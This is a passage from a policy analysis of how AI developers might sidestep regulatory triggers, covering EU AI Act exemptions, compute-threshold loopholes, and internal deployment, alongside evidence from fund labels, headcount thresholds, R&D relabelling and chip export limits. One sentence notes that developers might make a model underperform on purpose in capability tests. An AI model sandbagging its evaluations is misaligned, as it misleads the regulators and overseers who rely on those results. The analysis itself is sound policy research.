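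The research exemption offers a larger benefit because it removes the Act's duties entirely. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues argue that these words do not clearly exclude commercial research. A firm could label product development as research, publish little of it, and patent the results to keep competitors out. Once it dominated the market and could easily afford compliance, it would give up the exemption and start selling. Data can also leak unintentionally from exempt projects into products, and a firm that suspects this has a reason not to check. Yew and colleagues compare the exemption with the one Japan used to justify killing about 330 whales a year as research.

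Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the same words more narrowly. They think the exemption is for systems built for scientific work, such as models that safety researchers train in order to study them, and that a company using AI to speed up the development of its commercial models should not qualify. The word "sole" supports their reading, because a system that also helps to build a commercial product has a second purpose. Even on the broader reading, the exemption ends when the firm puts the result on the market. Until then, it would give Kestrel time and privacy, which matters most for systems that could do harm before anyone outside the company uses them.

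The other exemption Yew and colleagues examine is for open-source release. The Act exempts some freely licensed models and systems from duties, but not high-risk systems or models with systemic risk. It does not precisely define a free and open-source licence. A firm could qualify for the exemption without giving the public the benefit legislators intended, by publishing a model that costs so much to run that hardly anyone else can use it or by leaving out documentation others would need.

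The third way to redescribe a purpose is to broaden it. Education is a high-risk area under Annex III, and providers of high-risk systems have heavier duties than providers of general-purpose models. In a case study, Yew and colleagues imagine a company that has an AI system for schools but launches it as a general-purpose model, with teaching as one of its many uses. The company reaches the same pupils with fewer duties. Yew and colleagues note that some companies already describe AI as general-purpose while also offering it for education, but an honest seller of a general-purpose product would do the same.

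The move is also legally weak because the Act distinguishes models from systems. A company that gives schools a finished application with an interface has supplied a system, whatever it calls the launch. The question is then whether the system's intended purpose includes education.

### The Commission's answer to disclaimers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) address both narrow and broad descriptions of a system's purpose. If a provider's materials present a system as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and the system as high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

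Nor can a provider rely on a sentence in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. It must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. For Kestrel's writing assistant, the position would be roughly as follows:

| How Kestrel presents the assistant | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| For any office task, with no mention of hiring | High-risk |
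| Terms of service exclude hiring, but a sales video shows the assistant ranking applicants | High-risk |
| All materials limit it to drafting and editing text, and exclude hiring | Not high-risk |

The education company's plan would therefore backfire, since calling the system general would bring every foreseeable high-risk use into its purpose. Narrowing the purpose still works but costs more, because Kestrel would have to stop advertising to personnel departments and could lose those customers to a competitor. The guidelines thus raise M, the cost of changing the attribute in the evasion condition, without requiring a regulator to find out what Kestrel's managers privately intend.

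A purpose-based trigger that covers foreseeable uses depends partly on capability. A program that can only sort parcels has no foreseeable use in hiring, however vaguely its maker describes it. But a capable assistant has dozens of foreseeable high-risk uses, and its provider has to exclude each one it does not want to be responsible for.

A provider could challenge this in court, because the Act defines intended purpose by the information the provider supplies and treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose. Deeming a provider to intend every use it failed to exclude comes close to merging the two. The Commission could reply that a company that advertises a tool for everything has supplied exactly the information the definition covers. That reply is strong against sweeping advertisements but weaker against a provider that says little about how its tool should be used.

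The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May was still advising clients based on the draft.

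### What practitioners find unclear

Many companies had assumed that a general-purpose assistant was not high-risk until a customer used it for a high-risk purpose. *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (Smith, 2026), published two days after the European Commission's draft guidelines, points out that the draft changes that assumption for some of them. *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (DLA Piper, 2026), from another law firm, says the new position is effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems. Many providers promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and DLA Piper thinks the standard for excluding such uses may be high.

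The presumption also affects who has to comply when a customer uses an assistant to rank applicants. Article 25 transfers duties to a customer who changes the purpose of a system that was not already high-risk. The duties pass to the customer if the provider consistently excluded hiring, but would seem to stay with the provider if it marketed the assistant for everything, because the system was then high-risk from the start. The careful exclusion that the Commission asks for is also what Yew and colleagues warned about.

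Slaughter and May doubt that transferring a provider's duties to the customer will work well. It is unclear whether a customer changes a system's purpose merely by using it for something new, or must modify it in some way. Many of the duties also require knowing how the system works, and a customer may have little or no access to that information. An employer that bought a writing assistant could hardly document how Kestrel trained the model.

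Providers also don't know where one system ends and the next begins. A company might divide an applicant-ranking tool into one program that extracts facts from CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores, and call each a minor procedural aid. The draft rules this out by assessing the programs as a whole. DLA Piper explains that the assessment of personnel software depends mainly on whether the combined system materially influences a decision about a person. But Slaughter and May find no general rule for drawing the boundary between systems, and a company acting in good faith may still get it wrong.

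Usage terms cause a similar difficulty for foreign providers. In separate guidelines on transparency, the Commission suggests that incidental or unauthorised use in Europe should not by itself make the Act's obligations apply. Slaughter and May ask how a provider could show that a use was unauthorised if prohibiting it in the usage terms may not be enough. Some providers may keep their products out of Europe instead, which would be a drawback of preventing providers from using disclaimers to avoid obligations, rather than a form of evasion.

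Yew and colleagues hoped that technical standards and independent assessments would close many of these gaps, but the standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

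### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American legislators faced the same choice between design and capability in laws on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, enacted the same year, covers a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship.

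If many of Kestrel's customers started confiding in its writing assistant, Kestrel's intent would not matter under California's definition, because the assistant can evidently meet a social need. In New York, the company could argue that it designed the assistant for drafting letters.

New York's definition of an AI companion specifies how the product simulates a relationship: it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A regulator can look for these features, so the definition depends partly on what the product does. But the features are joined by "and", so a developer might avoid the definition by removing only the unprompted questions.

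California reintroduces purpose through its exceptions, which exclude chatbots used only for such things as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. New York excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Relabelling a companion chatbot as a productivity tool would therefore help a developer more in New York, where marketing is part of the test, than in California, where conversations showing that people use it for companionship would be evidence against the developer. Almost any fluent general assistant can comfort a lonely person, so California's definition may cover far more products than the legislature intended. Its scope depends largely on how courts read "only".

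### What counts as training computation

A developer can exploit a compute threshold without misdescribing anything, because the loophole depends on which operations the law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that make a model more capable without increasing the counted computation. It compares the EU AI Act with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and with California's vetoed SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the American half of the analysis is now useful mainly as a guide for other thresholds.

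| Technique | Position under the EU AI Act | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | Probably counts | Count it if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training (proposed for the US) |
| Reuse: training a new model with the help of an existing one | Not addressed | Cover the new model if the old one was over the threshold, or divide the threshold by about ten |
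| Expansion: adding untrained parts to a trained model | Both rounds of training probably count, but the saving does not | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
| Inference: computing for longer on each answer | Does not appear to count | Convert the excess into training computation and add it |

The 15 percent figure is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. Counting every adjustment would be impractical, since one public website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest addition that reliably makes a model better. Its error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training computation. Because this error has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, they required a 2 percent improvement to be confident that it was real. The necessary increase in computation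 is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

This limits the loophole but leaves a smaller one. If Kestrel trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 1.2 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count because it used only 13 percent as much computation as the original training. The uncounted amount would at least be small, and Kestrel couldn't split a large round of fine-tuning into several small ones to avoid the rule, because Pistillo and Villalobos would add repeated rounds together. A more serious problem is that the amount of computation doesn't reliably indicate how much fine-tuning improves a model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original computation. California's SB 53 more simply includes later fine-tuning in its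 total.

The two fixes for reused models differ in how much a regulator must estimate. Dividing the threshold by ten assumes that reuse cuts computation about tenfold, but the savings in the studies they cite range from a factor of two to 50. It would also lower the European threshold to 10^24 operations. When they wrote, fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model that large, but they concede that the number could grow quickly because a team of six had built one successful reused model. The other fix, covering any new model whose "teacher" was over the threshold, avoids the estimate. It applies even if the developer never sells the teacher, provided the regulator knows the teacher exists.

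The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models deal with some of this, but lawyers' accounts of them are hard to reconcile. Slaughter and May report that the teacher model's computation does not count towards a student model's total when the Commission assesses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the original model's computation does count when deciding whether a smaller variant is a general-purpose model. If both are right, the provider of a student model would have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models but not the heavier ones for systemic risk.

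The proposed fix for the inference loophole is the furthest from a simple rule. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, in general, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer improves a model about as much as 100 times more training. They would therefore treat a model trained with 10^24 operations as if it had been trained with 10^26 if it computed a thousand times longer than usual. But a customer may decide how long a model works on a question long after training has ended, so developers could no longer calculate in advance whether they were covered. That ability was the main attraction of a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also suspect that developers may not benefit from using the loophole, because every answer becomes more expensive.

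All four repairs estimate a model's ability from a count of operations, and the regulator can apply them only if it knows how the developer made the model. The AI Act already has a less mechanical remedy, since the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Slaughter and May think the Commission may need to use its flexibility with some urgency. Designation would not cover a specialised model for finding software vulnerabilities or for biological research, because only general-purpose models can carry systemic risk under the Act. The developer of such a model would fall outside the systemic-risk duties without having tried to avoid them.

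Developers could also exploit rules that test for capability directly. Yew and colleagues expect some to choose benchmarks on which their models look unimpressive, or to make a model underperform on purpose. They suggest that standards specify the tests and that independent assessors carry out the risk assessments.

### Systems that never leave the company

Many duties apply when a developer releases a model. Kwon and Casper examined what happens when a company uses its most capable model only internally, for example to write code or design the next model. These models often have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers than public versions do. Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

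The Senate bill has the widest gap. It would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban deployment without compliance. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so the ban could not be enforced against a company that gave no outsider access to its model.

The California and New York laws require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively", so a developer could call months of daily use an experiment, and regulators would have no release date to check that claim against.

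In Europe, a company can put a system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this probably covers internal deployment. A general-purpose model inside such a system would then usually be covered too. But providers largely decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A company that retrains its internal model a little every day could describe each change as immaterial, even if the changes together made the model much more capable.

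As one option, Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does rather than how the company describes it. Under this substance test, a regulator would ask whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. If Kestrel's model wrote most of the company's code and could start training runs, it would be covered even if the company called it a research prototype in every internal memo.

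They acknowledge that regulators cannot easily verify such facts and would depend on the company to report them. They describe an alternative, a limit on the total computation a system uses while running, which would be harder to manipulate and easier to check. But this limit might not match the risk closely, since a dangerous system may need little computation and a harmless one may need a lot.

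Under either version, the regulator first has to learn that the system exists. Customers, journalists and competitors may notice what a product on sale can do, but only the company's own staff see an internal system. Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential. New York's registration requirement partly helps by giving the state a list of large developers, but the list does not include the systems they run internally.

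## Measured relabelling and threshold avoidance in other regulated fields

Lawyers have found many loopholes in AI statutes, but the statutes are too new for anyone to have counted the firms that use those loopholes. Other fields have laws with similar triggers, and there are years of data on how firms respond to them. European investment funds take on duties according to the purpose their managers declare. French employers take on duties when they reach 50 workers, and Chinese companies get a tax cut if they spend enough on research. In some of these cases a firm could change either a label or its conduct, and researchers have measured how many firms did each.

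### Purpose labels on European funds

The Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has applied in the EU since March 2021, sorts investment funds into three classes named after its articles. An Article 9 fund has sustainable investment as its objective, an Article 8 fund promotes environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 covers the rest. Fund managers choose the class themselves and must justify it in published documents. The trigger is therefore a declared purpose, and a greener class carries more legal risk.

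At first, managers reclassified their funds upwards because a green classification helped the funds sell. *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months*, an article by the fund data company Morningstar, reports 696 upgrades and 16 downgrades in one quarter of 2022. Most of the upgrades were from Article 6 to Article 8.

That summer the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) clarified that an Article 9 fund may hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging. Managers also had to make more detailed disclosures from January 2023. Bioy, Wang and Carabia (2023), in *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds*, searched prospectuses, factsheets and company websites to see how managers reacted. Between the end of September and early January, managers moved 307 funds from Article 9 to Article 8. These funds held €175 billion, or 40 percent of the money in the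 class.

Whether the funds also changed what they owned is a separate question, which Allcott, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing*, answered with monthly data on about 20,500 European funds. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in reclassified funds) − (change in funds that were never reclassified)

The subtraction removes trends that affect all funds, such as a general move away from coal. Allcott and colleagues followed each fund from nine months before to nine months after its reclassification and left out funds that changed class more than once.

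They found that investors did not withdraw money from downgraded funds. The companies in those funds' portfolios became slightly more polluting, starting a few months before the downgrade, but across all downgrades the change could have been due to chance. Funds that moved from Article 9 to Article 8 did shift towards heavier emitters. The portfolio changes were still small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much funds ordinarily differ).

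The downgrades were evasion in the broad sense, because the managers escaped a duty and left their conduct largely unchanged, but many look like honest corrections. Bioy and colleagues found that 41 percent of the downgraded funds were passive (they copy an index), and nearly all of these tracked climate benchmarks defined in EU law. Their managers explained that the indexes were not designed to hold only investments that are sustainable under SFDR. Some said they would return the funds to Article 9 if regulators confirmed that the benchmarks qualified. Two Nordic firms, DNB and Danske Invest, kept their funds in Article 9 while they waited for an answer.

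Keeping the label also did not prove that a fund deserved it. Only 6.3 percent of Article 9 funds planned to put between 90 and 100 percent of their money into sustainable investments, and just 36 funds in the sample aimed for 100 percent. Some managers who downgraded their funds may simply have read the clarification more carefully than those who kept the label.

Funds lost little by giving up the label because investors barely noticed it. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 1,465 European investors, who each divided €1,000 among four funds, then repeated the task with a new set of funds and extra information about them. Showing the SFDR class in the industry's usual format raised the share going to Article 9 funds by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A colour-coded version with a short explanation raised it by 10.1 points. In the evasion condition, M (the cost of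 changing the trigger) is close to zero when customers don't understand the label.

Some evidence suggests that the regulation changed the conduct of funds in the strictest category, Article 9. Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2025), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing*, found that these funds scored lower on an index of greenwashing after SFDR took effect, mainly because they shifted money towards low-carbon companies. Article 8 funds showed no such improvement. Allcott and colleagues also found better environmental scores among Article 9 funds when the rules took effect, though again by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The disagreement is mostly about whether an effect of that size matters.

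### Rules on fund names

ESMA next tried a trigger that investors do understand, the words in a fund's name. In May 2024 it published guidelines on environmental, social and governance (ESG) terms, and existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

| Words in the name | What the fund must do |
|---|---|
| Social, governance or transition terms | Use 80 percent of investments to meet its environmental or social aims, and exclude tobacco, controversial weapons and companies that violate social safeguards |
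| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" | All of the above, and exclude companies that earn more than set shares of revenue from fossil fuels |
| "Sustainable" and similar terms | All of the above, and put at least half its money into sustainable investments |

A manager whose fund fell short could change the name or the investments. ESMA (2025) collected the notices that the 25 largest managers sent to shareholders, which covered 924 funds. Managers renamed 600 of them and rewrote the investment policy of 530. About a third of the renamed funds also got a new policy, so roughly 400 funds changed only their name and a little over 300 changed only their policy.

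Although they could easily have avoided new restrictions, more than half of these managers accepted at least some. For some, the restriction did not change what they invested in, because they had already excluded the companies concerned without saying so. The sample also leaves out managers who did nothing. Across the whole market, Morningstar's *How SFDR 2.0 Could Reshape ESG Fund Flows* counted at least 1,733 renamed funds since January 2024, about 37 percent of those in scope.

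The choice depended on how much a fund would have had to sell. ESMA measured the share of each portfolio invested in companies that broke the fossil-fuel limits, which it called the compliance gap. Each extra percentage point in the gap raised the probability of a name change by about two percentage points. The evasion condition predicts this pattern, because a wider gap raises the cost of complying but not the cost of a new name. Among funds with some fossil-fuel holdings, those of American managers were about 65 percent more likely to change name than comparable European ones, and ESMA suspects that political hostility to ESG investing in the United States also played a part.

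Changing a fund's name had financial consequences. Funds that add an ESG term to their name attract 9 percent more inflows, and those that add an environmental term attract 16 percent more, according to ESMA (2026), citing ESMA's *Fund names* (2025). Investors responded to these plain words even though they had ignored the difference between Article 8 and Article 9.

Some fund managers tried to keep the benefit of an ESG name without the duties attached to it. Almost half of the funds that dropped every ESG term adopted "Scored", "Screened", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed" instead. None of these words is on ESMA's list, but ESMA warned that they could cause problems if managers use them to hint at ESG features. Developers would have a similar incentive to look for synonyms if an AI law listed "superintelligence" as a trigger word.

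ESMA judged its own guidelines a success. The fossil-fuel holdings of funds with environmental or sustainability names fell from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion through renaming alone. Fossil-fuel holdings in funds that kept their ESG terms then fell by more than 40 percent, though this was partly because investors withdrew money, and the trend began before the guidelines. Morningstar's analysts were less impressed by the renaming, concluding from a review of 132 funds that most strategies had stayed the same (Mitra, 2025, *Esma ESG rules prompt fund name changes*).

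Both can be right, because the guidelines exist to stop fund names from misleading investors. Removing "sustainable" from the name of a fund that owns oil companies achieves that aim, even though the fund still owns them. A similar change of name would not achieve the aim of a law against dangerous AI development.

European legislators have since moved further away from declared purpose. According to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), a Turkish news report, negotiators agreed in November 2026 to replace SFDR's classes with three new categories. Each requires at least 70 percent of a product's investments to match its stated strategy. The rules will apply two years after publication. This is a simple substance test, since an auditor can calculate the percentage from a list of holdings.

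### Clusters at numerical thresholds

When a law uses a number, researchers can look for bunching, an unusual cluster on the favourable side of it. They first count how many firms or products there are at each size. Next they fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, to estimate what the counts near it would have been without the law. The excess is

B = Σ (actual count − expected count)

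where the sum runs over the sizes just on the favourable side. If the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 49 employees and there are 1,600, the excess is 600. There should be a matching shortage on the other side, because the extra firms came from somewhere.

The method is useful because it doesn't depend on firms admitting what they did. But it needs enough firms to draw a reliable curve, and it shows only that the reported numbers cluster, not whether the firms stayed small or miscounted.

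Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and to share profits with staff. In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily as firm size increases, roughly following a power law. France has more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern would produce, and the number then drops.

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how costly the laws must be to produce this shape. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and the laws act as a tax on labour in any firm above the threshold. A manager who could handle 52 workers stays at 49 to avoid the tax, while one who could handle 200 pays it. The size of the bulge shows how many workers managers will forgo to stay below the threshold, and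 the drop beyond it shows how much the larger firms have shrunk. The paper puts the cost of the laws at the equivalent of a 2.3 percent variable tax on labour.

In the evasion condition this figure is C, the cost of complying, not what a firm pays to avoid the laws. The harm to the economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall to absorb the cost. In a working-paper version based on the years 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 percent of GDP if wages can fall and above 5 percent if they cannot. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

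A good part of the bunching at 49 employees seems to be misreporting, though the discussion so far has assumed that reported headcounts are accurate. In 2022 the economist Philippe Askenazy and colleagues compared the headcounts that French firms declare with headcounts computed from payroll records, and found a much larger cluster in the declared figures. Some of the misreporting may be innocent, since the legal count has its own rules for part-time and temporary staff and can differ from the payroll total.

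If firms misreport their headcount, they waste less because they still hire the people they need, but their workers lose the legal protections that apply at 50 employees. A compute threshold has the same problem, since developers count their own FLOP under disputed rules. A regulator that saw several models reported at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP would not know whether the developers had trained smaller models or counted in their own favour, unless it could check the reports against separate records, as payroll records allow for headcount. Bills from companies that rent out chips might be usable for this.

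Vehicle weight is harder to misreport, because an inspector can put a car on a scale. Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier in steps as cars get heavier, so a carmaker whose model is just below a step gains by adding a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee found that about 10 percent of vehicles bunch at the steps. They then used a change of policy to see the choice that carmakers faced. The government introduced a subsidy for cars that beat their target, and a carmaker could qualify by burning less fuel or by adding weight to get an easier target. Comparing cars sold in 2008 with those sold in 2012 showed carmakers responding on weight as well as on fuel. (Chip makers have likewise designed AI processors to fit just inside export limits.)

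The cars actually became heavier, which made them more dangerous to other road users, whereas relabelling alone would not have changed their safety. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that the costs of heavier cars, including this danger, caused a loss of $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, or $700 million a year.

### Research spending that firms relabelled

A threshold on research spending combines a number with a label, because someone has to decide which spending counts as research. Under a 2008 tax reform in China, companies whose research and development (R&D) spending exceeds a set share of sales can pay corporate tax at 15 percent instead of 25. The share is 3 percent for the largest companies and 6 percent for the smallest.

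A hypothetical company has sales of 300 million yuan, taxable profits of 30 million and R&D spending of 7.5 million. It needs 9 million in R&D to qualify, and qualifying would save it 3 million a year. It could spend the missing 1.5 million on engineers or, more cheaply, move 1.5 million of office costs into the research account.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used administrative tax records to separate real R&D spending from relabelled costs. Reported R&D clusters just above the share required for the tax cut, but the clustering alone could reflect either. Chinese companies record R&D as part of their administrative expenses. Hiring engineers therefore raises a company's reported R&D without changing its other administrative expenses, while relabelling office costs as R&D lowers those other expenses by the amount relabelled.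 Companies just above the threshold had unusually low other administrative expenses, which suggests relabelling.

To estimate how much reported R&D is relabelled, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each company chooses how much real R&D to do and how much other spending to relabel as R&D. Relabelling becomes more expensive as a company does more of it, for example because the tax office is more likely to notice. Only real R&D makes the company more productive later, so later productivity helps to tell the two apart. The values that best fitted the tax records imply that relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of reported R&D and that doubling real R&D would raise productivity by 9 percent.

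The 24.2 percent figure is a model-based estimate and would change if the model's figure for the cost of relabelling were wrong. The accounting evidence can reveal only costs that companies moved out of administrative expenses. Still, about three quarters of the reported R&D was apparently genuine, even though the reward for crossing the threshold was large.

Chen and colleagues also found that where relabelling is common, a threshold does better than a tax credit, which pays a company in proportion to its research spending. One likely reason is that a credit rewards every relabelled yuan, while under a threshold a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to qualify.

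Chinese companies had an incentive to overstate their research spending, whereas a developer near a $1 billion trigger based on AI research spending would have an incentive to understate it. If developers could hide the same share, 24.2 percent, a developer could spend up to about $1.32 billion before its accounts showed $1 billion (1 ÷ 0.758 = 1.32). A legislature that expected this could set the threshold at $758 million, but the obligations would then also cover honest developers that spend between $758 million and the intended $1 billion.

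To escape the annual threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, Kestrel would have to reclassify a sixth of its budget, well within the range that Chinese companies reclassified. Under the 36-month total in Ball's later draft, it would have to reclassify 72 percent of $3.6 billion, three times the Chinese share. The longer period probably does more to prevent relabelling than a tighter definition of research could.

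Auditors could also use the Chinese test. If Kestrel's reported spending on frontier research fell by $200 million in the year a law took effect, and its reported spending on speech recognition for call centres rose by the same amount, they could ask what had happened to the chips and the staff. If both were still working on the same model, Kestrel would have relabelled the spending without changing the work. Kestrel has some reason to be careful about what it reports, since a developer that tells the regulator it spends little on frontier AI may be telling investors it spends a lot.

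### Banks that can choose their supervisor

An American bank can operate under a state or federal charter, and it can switch. The charter determines who supervises it. National banks answer to a single federal agency. State-chartered banks answer to both their state and one of two federal agencies, and there were roughly 5,000 of them in the early 2010s, compared with 1,333 national banks (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*). Many supervisors are funded by the fees banks pay, so they have an interest in attracting banks. This is the classic setting for charter arbitrage, in which an organization chooses its legal form to get lighter treatment.

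*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners give to the same banks. For many state-chartered banks, the two take turns at fixed intervals, applying the same rules and the same scale, which runs from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Because a fixed timetable determines who examines a bank next, any regular difference between the ratings comes from the examiners and not from the bank. Comparing the ratings of state and national banks would not reveal which supervisors are lenient, since weaker banks may prefer one kind of charter.

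Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks with more lenient state supervisors were more likely to end up in severe distress, which suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the claim that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there.

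The main sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, so it provides little evidence about the largest banks, which resemble frontier AI developers more closely. The study also identifies a reason a bank might want a different supervisor, but doesn't show that banks switch for that reason. In 2014, Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, studied banks that did switch. Banks that changed charter tended to get better ratings than similar banks, and later failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that supervisors rated newcomers generously.

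A substance test for AI developers would depend on its examiners in the same way. Halving the chance of detection was enough to make Kestrel reword its mission instead of complying. Federal and state examiners differed by about a factor of two in how often they downgraded a bank, even though they were applying a detailed common scale to balance sheets. Compute thresholds require less judgement, but an official must still decide whether to check the developer's count.

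A company benefits from choosing its supervisor only if the law assigns supervisors by legal form. A developer gains nothing by moving its headquarters to a state with a lenient attorney general if other states' laws apply wherever it offers its models.

### Labels compared with attributes

| Trigger | What firms changed | Scale | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's declared objective | Article 9 class | 40 percent of the class's assets in about three months | Very small |
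| Words in a fund's name | Name, investment policy or both | 600 of 924 funds renamed in a year | None in many renamed funds, some divestment in those that kept their ESG terms |
| R&D as a share of sales | Accounts and research | 24.2 percent of reported R&D relabelled | The rest apparently real |
| 50 employees | Reported and actual headcount | Visible cluster below 50 | Partly real, partly misreported |
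| Vehicle weight | The cars | About 10 percent of vehicles | Real |

Labels seem to change faster than products. Fund managers reclassified two fifths of Article 9 assets in a single winter, while Ito and Sallee compared cars four years apart, and adding weight to a car means altering it. But the deadlines also differed. Fund managers had to make their documents accurate by a date in January, and they might have responded more slowly with a later deadline.

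Costs are harder to compare across the fields because the published figures measure different things: lost inflows for funds, compliance costs in France and harm to the public in Japan. The better evidence comes from the two cases in which the same firm could either relabel or change what it did. Among ESMA's funds, managers chose a new name alone in roughly 400 cases and a new policy, with or without a new name, in about 500. In China, relabelling made up a quarter of what companies reported. Relabelling was the cheaper option in both cases, but most of the firms' response still included a change, on paper or in practice, to what they did. Both systems gave firms some reason not to relabel, since a fund would lose the value of a green name and a Chinese company risked a tax audit. Where no such deterrent existed, as with the Article 9 class, almost nothing changed except the label.

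The funds also offer a way to tell an honest correction from an evasive one, which is to check whether the new label describes the conduct better than the old one did. A fund full of oil companies that stops calling itself sustainable passes this test, but one that replaces "Sustainable" with "Committed" may not. A developer that gives up its plan for superhuman AI, sells the chips and rewrites its mission also passes. If it rewrites the mission but keeps the chips and the research team, the new mission is less accurate than the old one. To apply the test, a regulator needs a record of the conduct from before the change, so it would have to start collecting one before the duty takes effect.

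How far these findings apply to AI developers depends partly on whether public attention restrains firms. Frontier developers are under constant scrutiny from journalists, rivals and their own staff, unlike a French firm with 49 employees. But the 25 managers in ESMA's sample run €7.5 trillion in total, and campaigners watched them closely. One German group, Finanzwende, published a count of 674 funds that it accused of avoiding climate rules by changing their names. The managers had still renamed the funds, publicly and lawfully. Scrutiny makes detection more likely, but detection matters little where relabelling carries no penalty.

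Evasion also costs a large developer less, relative to what it saves, than it costs most firms in these studies. The legal work for a new charter or a division of accounts costs about the same whether the duty it avoids would cost $1 million or $100 million a year.

With only five to ten developers at the frontier, a regulator has too few cases to detect avoidance statistically by looking for an unusual cluster just below the threshold. A single model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP might be evasion, or the developer might have had only enough chips for that much training. But with so few companies to watch, the regulator can ask to see the plans for the training run, including any earlier version that was larger, a kind of check the French labour inspectorate cannot make on every firm near 50 employees.

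## How AI companies have behaved under existing rules

AI companies have a short record under both kinds of trigger, and the longest part of it concerns chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China through performance limits and through end-use and end-user rules. The performance limits are capability-based because they depend on what a chip can do. The end-use and end-user rules resemble a purpose-based trigger because they depend on what a buyer wants the chip for and who the buyer really is.

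### Chips that Nvidia designed to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences for chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training language models, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it connects to other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

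The next month Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it did the same to its newer H100 and called the result the H800. BIS responded that October by dropping the connection test, lowering the limits on the score, and adding a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia designed the H20.

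| Chip | When a chip needed a licence | What Nvidia built |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | Score of 4,800 or more, and connection of 600 or more | Score 4,992, connection 400 |
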